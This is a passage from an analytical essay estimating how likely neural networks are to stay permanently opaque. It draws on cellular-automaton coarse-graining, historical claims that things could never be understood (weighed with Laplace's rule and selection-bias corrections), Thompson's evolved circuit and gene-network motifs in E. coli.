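The figure of 240 overstates how many automata became predictable, because some of the coarse versions are still complicated. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be irreducible. One coarse version of rule 110 merely reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 types. Another is completely predictable but conveys only that one particular five-cell pattern never appears after the start. The coarse version of rule 146 is much more informative, but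 nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld combined two rules into an irreducible automaton that still has an informative coarse version. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and someone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. Irreducibility alone therefore does not make a system opaque at every level of description. The example is artificial, though, so it is weak evidence about how often useful coarse versions exist.

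In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the same researchers argued that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, because large-scale rules tend to be simple. One of the paper's examples is a model of single-lane traffic in which black cells are cars. Replacing each pair of cells with its density of cars gives an automaton with three kinds of cell, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

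Larger scales are difficult to test by brute force. There are 65,536 ways to map blocks of four cells to black or white, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to map blocks of seven. At one mapping per millisecond, checking every mapping for blocks of seven would take about 10²⁸ years. Israeli and Goldenfeld's exhaustive search for such mappings stopped at four. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached seven on an ordinary laptop by building each mapping one piece at a time and abandoning it as soon as it violated the required match.

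Their search found 56 new cases in which one of the 256 rules is a coarse version of another, all with blocks of five or six cells. Some earlier attempts therefore failed to find a coarse version because their method was too slow. The search found no new cases with blocks of seven, so a larger search might not find many more.

Neural networks may be less likely than cellular automata to have useful coarse descriptions. Israeli and Goldenfeld's conclusion was about systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, and a cellular automaton applies one rule to every cell. A large network has billions of weights that training has adjusted separately. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has useful coarse descriptions.

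### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes a much broader claim than any of these theorems support. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a language model would give people a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied if-then rules based on interviews with specialists. Expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that a full explanation cannot exist.

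"Expert system" has two senses in the argument. If it means any possible set of readable rules, the failures of the 1980s show only that specialists and programmers could not write good enough rules by hand, not that all expert systems are weak. If it means only the systems built by hand, there is no reason to think that a full explanation of a language model would be equivalent to one of them. Researchers who study a trained network could find rules that no specialist would have thought of in an interview.

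Even if the argument worked, it would show only that a complete explanation of a model is impossible, not that the unexplained part is the valuable part. Lindsey and colleagues have partly explained one model's useful ability to work out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the state capital.

Cheng also argues that AI could not provide the missing explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a system from fully describing itself and a larger system would itself need explaining. Gödel's theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove about arithmetic, but a program can still print its own complete code, and programmers have written many that do. People can also sometimes check an explanation without understanding its source. For example, they can verify that two numbers multiply to a third without knowing how a computer found them.

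Cheng attributes the supposed limit to language and logic being discrete, while the quantities inside a language model vary continuously and all affect one another. But physicists routinely use equations to describe continuous quantities that affect one another, such as the positions of the planets. And language models run on digital computers, which store every weight as a finite string of bits.

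## Counting past claims that something could never be understood

The theorems leave open whether researchers could explain most of a language model's mechanisms, or answer one specific question about it. We can also estimate the chance of permanent opacity by taking an outside view. People have often declared that some subject would never be understood. The larger the share of those declarations that later failed, the lower the prior a new one deserves.

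Anyone counting these claims should record who made each one and when, what exactly the claimant said could never be understood, and what result would refute it. It's safest to write down the refuting result before looking up what happened, because a vague claim is easy to reinterpret to fit the outcome. Predictions of a long delay don't belong on the list, since "not for fifty years" is a different claim from "never". If nobody can say what would refute a claim, it belongs in a separate category, because the lack of a refutation is no evidence that it's true.

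### The composition of the stars

The best-known case is that of the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but would never find a way to study their chemical composition. He added that the stars' true average temperatures would always be hidden. In the passage reproduced in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*, he reasoned that people can investigate stars only by looking at them.

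Comte underestimated how much people can learn by looking. A prism spreads light into a spectrum, and each hot chemical element gives off light at its own set of wavelengths. Cooler gas of the same element absorbs those wavelengths and leaves dark lines in the spectrum. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, points out that Joseph Fraunhofer had measured such lines in sunlight in 1814 and had also found that the spectra of Sirius and Betelgeuse differed. These first clues were in print before Comte wrote, but he had evidently not read them. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched two dark lines in sunlight to the bright lines of sodium in the laboratory. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, four of them wrongly.

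When Comte's claim was refuted depends on the coding rule. If identifying one element in one star is enough, the claim lasted 24 years, or 29 for a star other than the Sun. If astronomers must measure how much of each element a star contains, it lasted about a century. Astronomers first tried to measure the temperatures of stars in 1909. In 1925, Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements, but doubted her own finding that hydrogen and helium were by far the most common. Reliable figures also required quantum theory, better spectrographs and many laboratory measurements.

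### Living matter

Early nineteenth-century chemists thought that nobody could make the substances found in living things from inorganic materials. They concluded that a "vital force" beyond chemists' understanding was needed to explain those substances, according to the Science History Institute's *Friedrich Wöhler*. In the usual story, Wöhler ended this belief in 1828 by making urea, a component of urine, in the laboratory.

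Historians have rejected that story. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, the historian Douglas McKie argued that Wöhler had not begun with inorganic matter, since his starting materials came from dried blood, hooves and horns, and that leading chemists were still arguing for a vital force twenty years later. The letter traces the legend to an 1882 obituary, but Ramberg, in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, thinks Wöhler and his closest colleagues probably started it soon after the experiment. Ramberg also notes that the synthesis did not logically disprove a vital force. The claim failed gradually, as chemists made more organic substances and worked out the reactions inside cells, so its failure has no clear date.

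Later scientists made more specific claims. The Spectator's *The Creed of a Physiologist* (1914), a book review, quotes the physiologist J. S. Haldane as writing that a mechanistic theory of heredity was not just unproven but impossible. Unlike ordinary vitalists, Haldane dismissed the vital force as a hypothesis invented to cover ignorance. His claim is easy to code, because any physical mechanism that passes traits from parent to offspring would refute it. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the core of such a mechanism in 1953. DNA has two strands whose chemical units pair in a fixed way, so each strand is a template for rebuilding the other.

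In his 1932 lecture "Light and Life", the physicist Niels Bohr argued that biologists should accept life as an elementary fact. The passage, reproduced in Science-Education-Research's *life is like the quantum of action*, refers to the impossibility of a physical or chemical explanation of the functions characteristic of life. Bohr thought an organism could not preserve and reproduce itself while being divided finely enough to analyse. Molecular biologists have since explained much of how cells reproduce, partly by studying their components outside the cell. Max Delbrück, one of the founders of molecular biology, took up biology under the influence of Bohr's lecture, so a claim that something is impossible can help prompt the research that refutes it.

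### Du Bois-Reymond's two limits and Hilbert's reply

The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave the dispute its slogan in an 1872 speech, *Limits of our knowledge of nature*. He said that scientists were used to admitting "ignoramus" (Latin for "we do not know") about the riddles of the physical world, but that they would have to say "ignorabimus" ("we will not know") about two questions. These were what matter and force ultimately are, and how matter gives rise to consciousness, even the simplest sensation.

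In the speech, he was optimistic about most of biology, though people often remember it as general pessimism about science. He imagined "astronomical knowledge" of a muscle, a gland or a fertilised egg, meaning knowledge of all its parts and their motions as exact as astronomers' knowledge of the planets. Such knowledge would make muscle contraction and the development of the egg just as clear as the planets' movements. It would do the same for everything material in the brain, including the motions that always accompany a given thought. But it would reveal only matter in motion, and he could see no way to explain the taste of something sweet by the motion of atoms.

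This limit applied even to minds far greater than ours. Du Bois-Reymond imagined such a mind assembling a perfect copy of Julius Caesar atom by atom. The copy would have Caesar's thoughts and memories, but the mind that built it still could not understand how the atoms produced them. Almost in passing, he made a separate claim about human weakness, that people would always be very far from knowing the position and motion of every atom. That claim still holds and is closer to what "intractably opaque" means.

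The mathematician David Hilbert opposed the slogan for decades. In 1900 he said that it must be possible to settle every definite mathematical problem, either by answering it or by proving that no solution is possible. In Königsberg in September 1930 he extended this to natural science, in a speech ending "We must know, we will know." He used Comte as evidence. In the version quoted in DeLancey's *Hilbert's Challenge*, Hilbert said that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because none exists.

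*David Hilbert's Radio Address* (Smith, 2014) recounts that the logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem the day before that speech, at another meeting in the same city. University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert* treats Hilbert's confidence as the opposite of Comte's mistake. Gödel had shown that any consistent system of axioms of the kind Hilbert wanted, if it covers arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable, and that adding axioms always leaves others. This ended Hilbert's plan to find axioms from which every truth in a field would follow. It did not identify a problem that humans can never solve, because a statement that one system leaves open may have a proof in another. Still, confident claims that everything is knowable have also failed, and lists of failed pessimistic claims leave those failures out.

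### Claims that people still dispute

*Reconsidering the ignorabimus* (Pecere, 2020) connects du Bois-Reymond's argument about consciousness to the present-day "hard problem", the question of why brain activity comes with any experience. The philosopher Colin McGinn has given a different reason for thinking that humans will not solve it. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that thing, as a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron. People can observe their experiences only through introspection and brains only through science, and McGinn argues that neither method reveals the link between the two. On this view, consciousness isn't mysterious in itself, and a different kind of mind might understand it.

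In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a hostile review of one of McGinn's books, Dennett (1991) objected that people do not think with their brains alone. Most could not do long division without pencil and paper, and language and computers extend their reach much further. Dennett also called the monkey a poor comparison, because it cannot understand questions about electrons and so is not baffled by them. He asked for an example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer. To Dennett, the intermediate level of description that McGinn thought people could probably never reach sounded like the "software" level that cognitive scientists already use.

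The objection about tools is the most useful for a forecast because it means nobody can infer the limits of human understanding from the brain alone. The point about the monkey weakens McGinn's analogy but doesn't show that his conclusion is false. The two sides disagree about whether a software-level description explains experience, so the objection that it does won't persuade anyone who shares McGinn's intuition.

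Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, objected that such arguments go from "we do not understand this" to "nobody can ever explain it", which is an argument from ignorance. Adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" supplies only a fact about the speaker. McGinn answered in The New York Review of Books that people can infer some kinds of knowledge from ignorance, and described consciousness as "possibly unsolvable". McGinn is right that ignorance can be evidence under Bayes' rule, but Churchland is right that it is weak evidence in a young science, because researchers would be ignorant at that stage whether or not the problem could be solved.

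The dispute has continued. In *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?*, Boudry (2017) announced a paper with Michael Vlerick against McGinn and other "New Mysterians". *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defended McGinn against another critic, Uriah Kriegel. Boudry counts the linguist Noam Chomsky among the mysterians. According to Dennett, Chomsky divides puzzles into problems, which people can solve, and mysteries, which they cannot, and puts free will among the mysteries. The claim about free will is very hard to code because philosophers don't agree on what would count as a solution.

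The 2012 blog post *Colin McGinn*, from the blog Man Without Qualities, links McGinn's view to the economist Friedrich Hayek's. Hayek's best-known claim of this kind concerns social orders such as markets. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he argued that prices depend on facts scattered among millions of people, which no observer could ever collect in full. Economists could therefore predict the general pattern of a market but not the individual prices. Hayek was claiming that markets are opaque only in their details, much as Israeli and Goldenfeld later found that some cellular automata are irreducible in detail but predictable in outline.

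### Laplace's rule of succession

The table codes these claims. It counts du Bois-Reymond and McGinn once between them on consciousness, because the same discovery would refute both.

| Claimant | Said to be beyond knowledge | What would refute it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comte, 1835 | Chemical composition of stars | Identifying an element in a star | Refuted |
| Comte, 1835 | Temperatures of stars | A sound measurement | Refuted |
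| Vitalist chemists, early 1800s | How organic substances form | Making them from inorganic matter and explaining the reactions | Refuted |
| Haldane, 1914 | Heredity as a physical mechanism | Finding the mechanism | Refuted |
| Bohr, 1932 | Physical explanation of life's characteristic functions | Such an explanation of reproduction | Refuted |
| Du Bois-Reymond, 1872; McGinn, 1989 | How matter produces consciousness | An explanation most specialists accept | Standing, disputed |
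| Du Bois-Reymond, 1872 | Position and motion of every atom | Measuring and calculating them | Standing |
| Hayek, 1974 | Individual prices in a market | Reliable forecasts of them | Standing |
| Du Bois-Reymond, 1872 | What matter and force ultimately are | No agreed test | Not counted |
| Chomsky | Free will | No agreed test | Not counted |

Of the eight claims that can be coded, three stand, a simple share of 37.5%. But simple shares are unreliable in small samples. Someone who knew only of Comte's claim about composition would get a share of zero and conclude, like Hilbert, that every such claim must fail.

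The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula that avoids this. If s of n past cases turned out a certain way, the probability that the next one will do so is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula holds if the cases are alike and independent, with some unknown long-run share p, and if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any cases come in. Each value then gets a weight proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, which measures how well it predicts the record. The weighted average of p is (s + 1)/(n + 2), the same share you would get by adding two imaginary cases to the record, one of each kind.

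With no cases at all, the rule gives a 1/2 chance that the next "never" claim will hold. Counting only Comte's refuted claim, which was Hilbert's example, lowers this to 1/3, still a fair chance. Counting the eight claims in the table gives 4/10, or 40%.

That figure depends heavily on the coding. The growth of biochemistry and molecular biology refuted all three claims about living matter, and spectroscopy refuted both of Comte's, so the claims within each group are not really independent. Counting each group as one claim leaves two refuted and three standing, and the rule then gives 4/7, or 57%. The table is also a short list, hand-picked to include several kinds of claim, so it illustrates the method but can't show how often such claims fail. Estimating that would require a much larger list and a correction for how the claims were selected.

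### Refuted claims are easier to remember

Claims that something could never be understood are quoted much more often if they proved wrong than if they have not yet been contradicted, because the mistakes make good stories. Astronomers are fond of citing Comte for this reason. This selection effect is similar to the one in journals, which publish successful explanations more readily than failed attempts.

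Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian's list contains 17 refuted claims and 3 standing ones. The standing share is 15%, or 18% by Laplace's rule. But suppose also that refuted claims have a 90% chance of getting onto such a list, and standing claims only 30%. Then the 17 refuted claims represent about 17/0.9 = 18.9 that people made, and the 3 standing ones represent 3/0.3 = 10. The corrected standing share is

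10 / (10 + 18.9) ≈ 35%

The correction depends only on the ratio of the two recording rates. Here a refuted claim is three times as likely to be on the list as one that still stands, so the correction triples the odds that a claim stands, from 3:17 to 9:17. If the ratio were nine, about 61% of claims would still stand.

Writers on forecasting have argued over a similar record of experts saying a technology was impossible or far off. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a forum essay, examines a few cases that Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky both used to show that such experts are unreliable. Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they look. Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, four years before he oversaw one (by the essay's dating), but when asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Wilbur Wright's prediction that people would not fly for fifty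 years is known only from his own recollection seven years later.

The essay argues more generally that a person who goes looking for four embarrassing predictions will probably find them whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so finding them barely favours either possibility. Four failures among four predictions drawn at random would strongly favour the 1% figure.

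A commenter on a similar essay, *Overconfident Pessimism*, noticed the same gap and asked how anyone could call experts overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. *Why is this style of pessimism repeatedly wrong?* gives perpetual motion and faster-than-light travel as examples where pessimists have been right so far.

For some subjects, it's unclear which way the bias in recorded claims runs. Philosophers keep discussing consciousness because it is unsolved, so claims about it may be better recorded than many forgotten claims that were refuted. A historian could measure the bias by classifying every "never" claim in a complete source, such as all the lectures given to one scientific society over fifty years, and comparing the results with popular lists to see which kinds of claim the lists omit.

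### A standing claim may still be false

Failed attempts to understand a system never prove that it is opaque, so a "never" claim can at best be counted as still standing. The exception is mathematics, where people can sometimes prove that a problem has no solution. Anyone who coded Comte's claim in 1850, before it was refuted, would have marked it as standing. Recent claims have also had less time to fail than old ones.

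To correct for this, let t be the share of all "never" claims that are true, and let r be the share of false ones that somebody has refuted by now. The standing claims then consist of all the true ones and the false ones that nobody has refuted yet:

standing share = t + (1 − t)(1 − r)

If the standing share is 35% and researchers have so far refuted 80% of the false claims, the share of true claims, t, is about 19%. If they have refuted only 65%, t is about zero, and every standing claim could be false. The corrected standing share is therefore an upper limit on t. The gap between them depends on how quickly researchers refute false claims, which nobody knows. Comte's two claims took between 24 and roughly 100 years to fail, depending on the claim and the test, so ten years without refutation is only weak evidence that a claim is true.

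### People do not call systems opaque at random

People say a system can never be understood when they have already tried and failed to understand it, or when it looks especially complicated. The share of these claims that are true is therefore not the same as the share of all poorly understood systems that are permanently opaque.

Imagine 1,000 poorly understood systems, of which 50 are intractably opaque. People have called 100 of them opaque, including 30 of the 50 that really are. A historian with perfect information would find that 30% of the claims are true, but only 5% of all 1,000 systems are opaque. Of the 900 systems that nobody has called opaque, 20 are, or about 2%.

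The right starting probability depends on what is already known about the new system. If people have called it opaque for the usual reasons, the starting probability should be 30%, but that figure already includes their opinion, which should not count again as evidence. Many people have called neural networks opaque, so a forecaster who starts from the record of "never" claims has to be careful not to count those opinions twice.

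The count may also err in the other direction, by missing things that humans can't understand. Dennett's monkey doesn't wonder about electrons. If something is beyond human understanding in the same way, nobody has asked about it or listed it as a mystery. This matters little for language models, since people can already ask precise questions about how a model works.

### What one person's record is worth

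Wentworth's low prior on opacity came partly from having called many systems opaque and later proving wrong about most of them. We can judge how much evidence such a record provides by comparing two imaginary people who each look at the same 100 unexplained systems, 20 of which are intractably opaque.

Suppose two people each judge the same 100 systems, 20 of which are opaque. The first person calls all 100 opaque. This person would say "opaque" whether or not a system was, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability that a system is opaque at 20%. The second person calls 16 of the 20 opaque systems opaque, and 8 of the other 80. These rates are 80% and 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Hearing the second person call a system opaque raises the odds that it is opaque from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

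Wentworth's old position was close to the first person's, because a blanket rule about everything that nobody designed to be understandable doesn't distinguish between those systems. The record is a good reason to ignore those earlier claims, but it doesn't show that the systems still unexplained are understandable, because a claim with a likelihood ratio of 1 isn't evidence for or against opacity. In the example, the person who called all 100 systems opaque had terrible judgement, but 20 of them are opaque.

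The record contains some direct evidence about systems, since the ones Wentworth was wrong about turned out to be understandable to some standard. If Wentworth had made ten such claims and eight had failed, Laplace's rule would give a 25% chance that the next one holds. But Wentworth gave no list or numbers, and both made the claims and judged whether they had failed. A follow-up comment to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical account of another forecaster's record, acknowledged that the way the examples were gathered affected how much readers should conclude from them. The same applies to examples people recall from their own past.

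A high error rate does not by itself prove bad judgement, either. If only 10 of 1,000 systems were opaque, the careful person in the example would correctly call 8 of them opaque and wrongly call 99 others opaque. About 93% of the claims of opacity would be false, but the likelihood ratio would still be 8. Telling a careful claimant from an indiscriminate one requires knowing which systems they thought people could understand.

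Du Bois-Reymond's speech is unusually informative because it contains judgements both about what was not yet understood and about what never could be. He called muscle contraction "hopelessly obscure" at the time but expected it to be explicable in principle, and physiologists now explain it by protein filaments that slide past one another. He said consciousness could never be explained, and it still has no agreed explanation. His record is better than Haldane's or Bohr's, but two groups of predictions are too few to calculate a success rate.

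Churchland's examples suggest that experts in young fields can rarely judge how hard a problem is. Astronomers once thought a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was a trivial problem, but explaining it required Einstein's general theory of relativity. Before 1953, many biologists thought they would have to work out how proteins fold before they could understand how traits are copied, but they solved the copying problem first. Churchland picked these cases to make a point, so they show that experts can badly misjudge difficulty but don't show how often this happens.

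### Which past cases resemble a neural network

The remaining choice is which past claims to include in the reference class, and it can affect the estimate more than any of the corrections. The claims in the table differ in how much understanding they deny, so each of the three claims about a language model is much closer to some of them than to others.

Hayek, writing about prices, and du Bois-Reymond, writing about atoms, both claimed that people could never have complete, detailed knowledge of a very large system. Both claims still stand, so Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that the next such claim will hold too. These claims are the natural comparison for the claim that people could never have a complete account of a language model. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can read every weight in a network, whereas nobody can read the position of every atom or the intentions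 of every buyer.

Each of the other six claims was that people could never answer a particular question, such as what stars are made of. Five have proved false and the one about consciousness still stands, so the rule gives 2/8, or 25%. If the consciousness claim is dropped because people disagree about what an answer would look like, the estimate falls to 1/7, or 14%. Whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is also a particular question. The first answers to it could still be wrong, as were four of the elements reported in Aldebaran and some early claims about what individual neurons do.

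None of the six cases closely resembles explaining most of a model's mechanisms. Biologists refuted Haldane by finding one mechanism of heredity, when they were still very far from explaining most of what happens in a cell. Such refutations therefore give more reason for optimism about answering single questions than about understanding whole systems.

With so few cases, a forecaster can get almost any estimate by choosing the reference class after seeing the results. It is better to choose the class first and also report the estimate under a second plausible class. If the two estimates are as far apart as 14% and 75%, the forecaster cannot get a usable prior from the record without first specifying which standard of understanding applies.

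## Evidence from systems that evolved rather than being designed

Systems shaped by selection, such as living cells and evolved circuits, are a closer reference class for neural networks than stars or market prices. Researchers have studied a few evolved systems in enough detail to show how well people can understand something that nobody designed to be understood.

### A circuit that relied on unconnected parts

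Unlike the engineer in Wentworth's anecdote, who refused to analyse an evolved circuit, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex analysed a real one that he had evolved in the 1990s. The circuit, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, had to distinguish between two electrical tones, one repeating 1,000 times a second and the other 10,000 times, by keeping its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

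Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small cells that a computer can rewire at any time. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner, and 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and how it connected to its four neighbours. The circuit had no clock to time the tones. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, but one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

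The genetic algorithm started with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave a higher score the more the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best setting went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm produced the other 49 by recombining and mutating settings, favoring those with high scores. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

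The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which stopped around generation 4,100.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that *clamped* cells one after another, holding each cell's output constant. The program kept every clamp that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells, and five of those had no wired path to the output. Clamping most of the five made the output only slightly less reliable. Clamping one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

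The circuit also depended on its particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the best setting onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. Heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies the circuit could tell apart. Engineers follow design rules that prevent this kind of dependence, but the genetic algorithm had no such rules.

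### How much of the circuit people explained

Thompson later went back to the circuit with his colleague Paul Layzell. They considered it probably the most bizarre evolved circuit reported until then, which makes it a hard test of whether people can understand evolved circuits.

They began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate, which outputs 1 or 0 according to a fixed rule. The resulting diagram had three parts, A, B and C, full of loops in which a signal could circulate. Digital designers avoid uncontrolled loops because their behaviour depends on exact timing. In the diagram, however, a high input cuts every loop in A and B. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 if either input is 1, so a 1 on one input makes the other irrelevant. Gates of this kind blocked the loops one after another, and A and B settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which supplies the output,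 was a loop that tended to hold its current value.

Next they sent in single pulses. The slower tone consists of 500-microsecond pulses, and the faster tone of 50-microsecond pulses. The output took the right value for the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, even though nothing in the circuit seemed to happen during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it. A chip of this type draws power mainly when its internal voltages change, and its power use fell to the resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. Some of these probes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity. Finally, they built a detector on the chip for signals too brief to see from outside, and it detected none.

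A software simulation did not reproduce the circuit's behaviour with any of the delays and stray capacitances tried, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Both had the same logic as the original, so whatever they lacked had to be a physical property of the original chip.

The saved history of the evolutionary run supported the same conclusion. The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

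From all this, Thompson and Layzell could explain most of the circuit. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate, and the form of the first 100 nanoseconds depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C convert that difference into a steady output. This step, which the researchers reproduced in simulation, depends on precise delays in the wires leading from A. The five unconnected cells all lie on or next to those wires. Changing these delays in the simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells, which suggests the cells fine-tune the delays.

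They could not explain how the length of a pulse changes the state A starts in. They guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They had ruled out most other possibilities, including heat from the chip's own activity.

They did answer whether the circuit might work for a long time and then suddenly fail, which matters a great deal to engineers. Some simple circuits do fail this way, and a five-second test would never reveal it. But in this circuit, every high half-cycle of the input forces all the cells back into the same logic state, so such a failure is very unlikely.

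Thompson and Layzell explained most of the mechanism and answered a specific question about safety, but their account was incomplete, so whether they succeeded depends on the standard. The engineer's refusal looks premature, since the circuit in the anecdote was probably no stranger than this one.

Neural networks should be easier to explain than this circuit in one respect and harder in another. The unexplained part of the circuit lies in the silicon, outside the 1,800 bits that specify it, whereas a network's weights determine its outputs on any suitable chip, apart from small rounding differences. But networks can be far larger. Two researchers needed a long list of methods to explain most of the circuit's 32 cells, and a large network has billions of weights.

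### Recurring patterns in a bacterium's gene network

Living cells are larger systems, and biologists have studied them for much longer. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,500 proteins. Around 300 of these are *transcription factors*, which switch genes on or off in response to conditions such as a shortage of food. Some transcription factors control the genes for others, so they form a network.

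Alon's evidence that this network has an understandable structure starts with counting patterns of links. A *network motif* is a pattern that occurs much more often in the real network than in random networks of the same size. *Book Review* gives figures for a map with 519 links between 424 nodes, each of which stands for a gene or group of genes.

The simplest motif is a gene that regulates itself. The map has 40 of these among its 424 nodes and 519 links. In a random network of the same size, each link is equally likely to end at any node, so it has a 1 in 424 chance of ending where it began. The expected number of self-regulating genes is therefore 519/424, or about 1.2.

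The other main motif is the *feed-forward loop*, in which gene X regulates gene Y, and both of them regulate gene Z. There are about 424³ ways to assign three nodes to these roles, and each of the three links is present with a probability of about 519/424². The expected number of feed-forward loops is therefore

424³ × (519/424²)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8

This is close to Alon's figure of 1.7, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The map has 42.

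Each link can either activate or repress a gene, so there are 2³ = 8 types of feed-forward loop. Two of them make up 80% of those in the map. In the most common type, all three links activate. Suppose that Z switches on only when both X and Y are present. When X appears, Y starts to build up according to

Y(t) = Yₘ(1 − e^(−αt))

where Yₘ is its final level and α is the rate at which the cell loses it. If Z needs Y to reach a level K, it switches on after a delay of

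T = (1/α) × ln(Yₘ / (Yₘ − K))

If K is half of Yₘ, the delay equals Y's half-life, the time Y would take to fall by half once the cell stopped making it. If the half-life is 30 minutes, a ten-minute signal has no effect on Z. But when X disappears, Z switches off at once. The loop therefore keeps the cell from making proteins in response to brief fluctuations in the signal.

In the other common type, Y represses Z. Z rises as soon as X appears and falls once Y has built up, which produces a pulse. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (Singh, Bhattacharya and Raman, 2026) reports that experiments in living cells have confirmed that motifs perform functions like these.

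A pattern that occurs 25 times as often as expected is good evidence that the network is not random, but people might still be unable to understand what the pattern does. The feed-forward loop is evidence against opacity because people can explain what it does in half a page.

### Why robustness may leave few workable designs

But the counts do not explain why evolution would produce patterns that people can understand. *Book Review* finds an explanation in Alon's later chapters. Molecules in a cell move randomly, and the number of copies of a protein varies from cell to cell, so a mechanism is of little use unless it works despite this randomness. Wentworth argues that very few designs do, and that people can understand those few.

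One example is a cell that measures a substance outside it using receptors on its surface. In the obvious design, receptors that have caught the substance activate signal molecules inside the cell, and some separate process deactivates them at a steady rate. A cell that happened to have 20% more receptors would then register a signal about 20% stronger. Cells avoid this problem by having the receptors do both jobs. In a simplified version, occupied receptors activate the signal molecules and empty ones deactivate them. If a cell has R receptors and a share b of them is occupied, the signal molecules settle at

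active / inactive = (k₁ × R × b) / (k₂ × R × (1 − b)) = k₁b / (k₂(1 − b))

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. R cancels out, so the number of receptors has no effect on the reading. An observer who did not know about this problem might think it wasteful for a receptor to undo its own work.

The body controls blood glucose in a similar way. Beta cells in the pancreas release insulin, which makes other cells use more glucose. The beta cells slowly multiply when blood glucose is above about 5 millimoles per litre and slowly die off when it is below. Their number can stop changing only when glucose is back at about 5, so glucose returns to that level in the long run, even if the person starts to eat or exercise more.

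A third mechanism, *kinetic proofreading*, reduces mistakes when a molecule has to bind to the right partner. The cell spends energy to start a one-way timer, and the next step goes ahead only if the partner is still attached when the time is up. Wrong partners fall off sooner. If 1% of the bound partners are wrong at the start, and half of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones stay attached, the error rate falls to about 0.02%. The delay and energy use look pointless to someone who doesn't know that they reduce errors.

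These examples show that some robust designs are understandable, but Wentworth also needs evidence that few other designs would work, which requires searching for alternatives. Researchers ran a brute-force computer search for chemical mechanisms that could reliably lay out the tissues of an embryo. Only a few tiny regions of the possible settings worked, all with much the same mechanism. This is better evidence, but such a search can cover only mechanisms simple enough to describe with a small number of settings, and larger, messier designs might be robust too.

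Thompson's circuit fits Wentworth's argument well. The genetic algorithm tested it on one chip in one room, so nothing penalised a design that depended on a quirk of that chip, and that quirk is the part nobody could explain. Thompson proposed evolving later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. If Wentworth is right, circuits evolved this way should be easier to understand, because quirks of a single chip would no longer help.

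### Whether motifs explain what a network does

A catalogue of motifs helps people understand a network only if each motif does roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Recent evidence for this is mixed.

Some patterns of gene regulation recur in very different organisms. *Regulatory variation controlling architectural pleiotropy in maize* examined ten possible patterns of three genes in two maize networks, one for leaves and one for tassels. Three of the patterns, including the feed-forward loop, were strongly over-represented in both networks. *Recurrent hypermotif regulatory circuits in developmental programs* (Adler and Medzhitov, 2026) examined the developing human intestine at nine stages, from 8 to 22 weeks after conception, and found the same five motifs over-represented at every stage. They are self-regulation, the feed-forward loop and three patterns in which two genes regulate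 each other.

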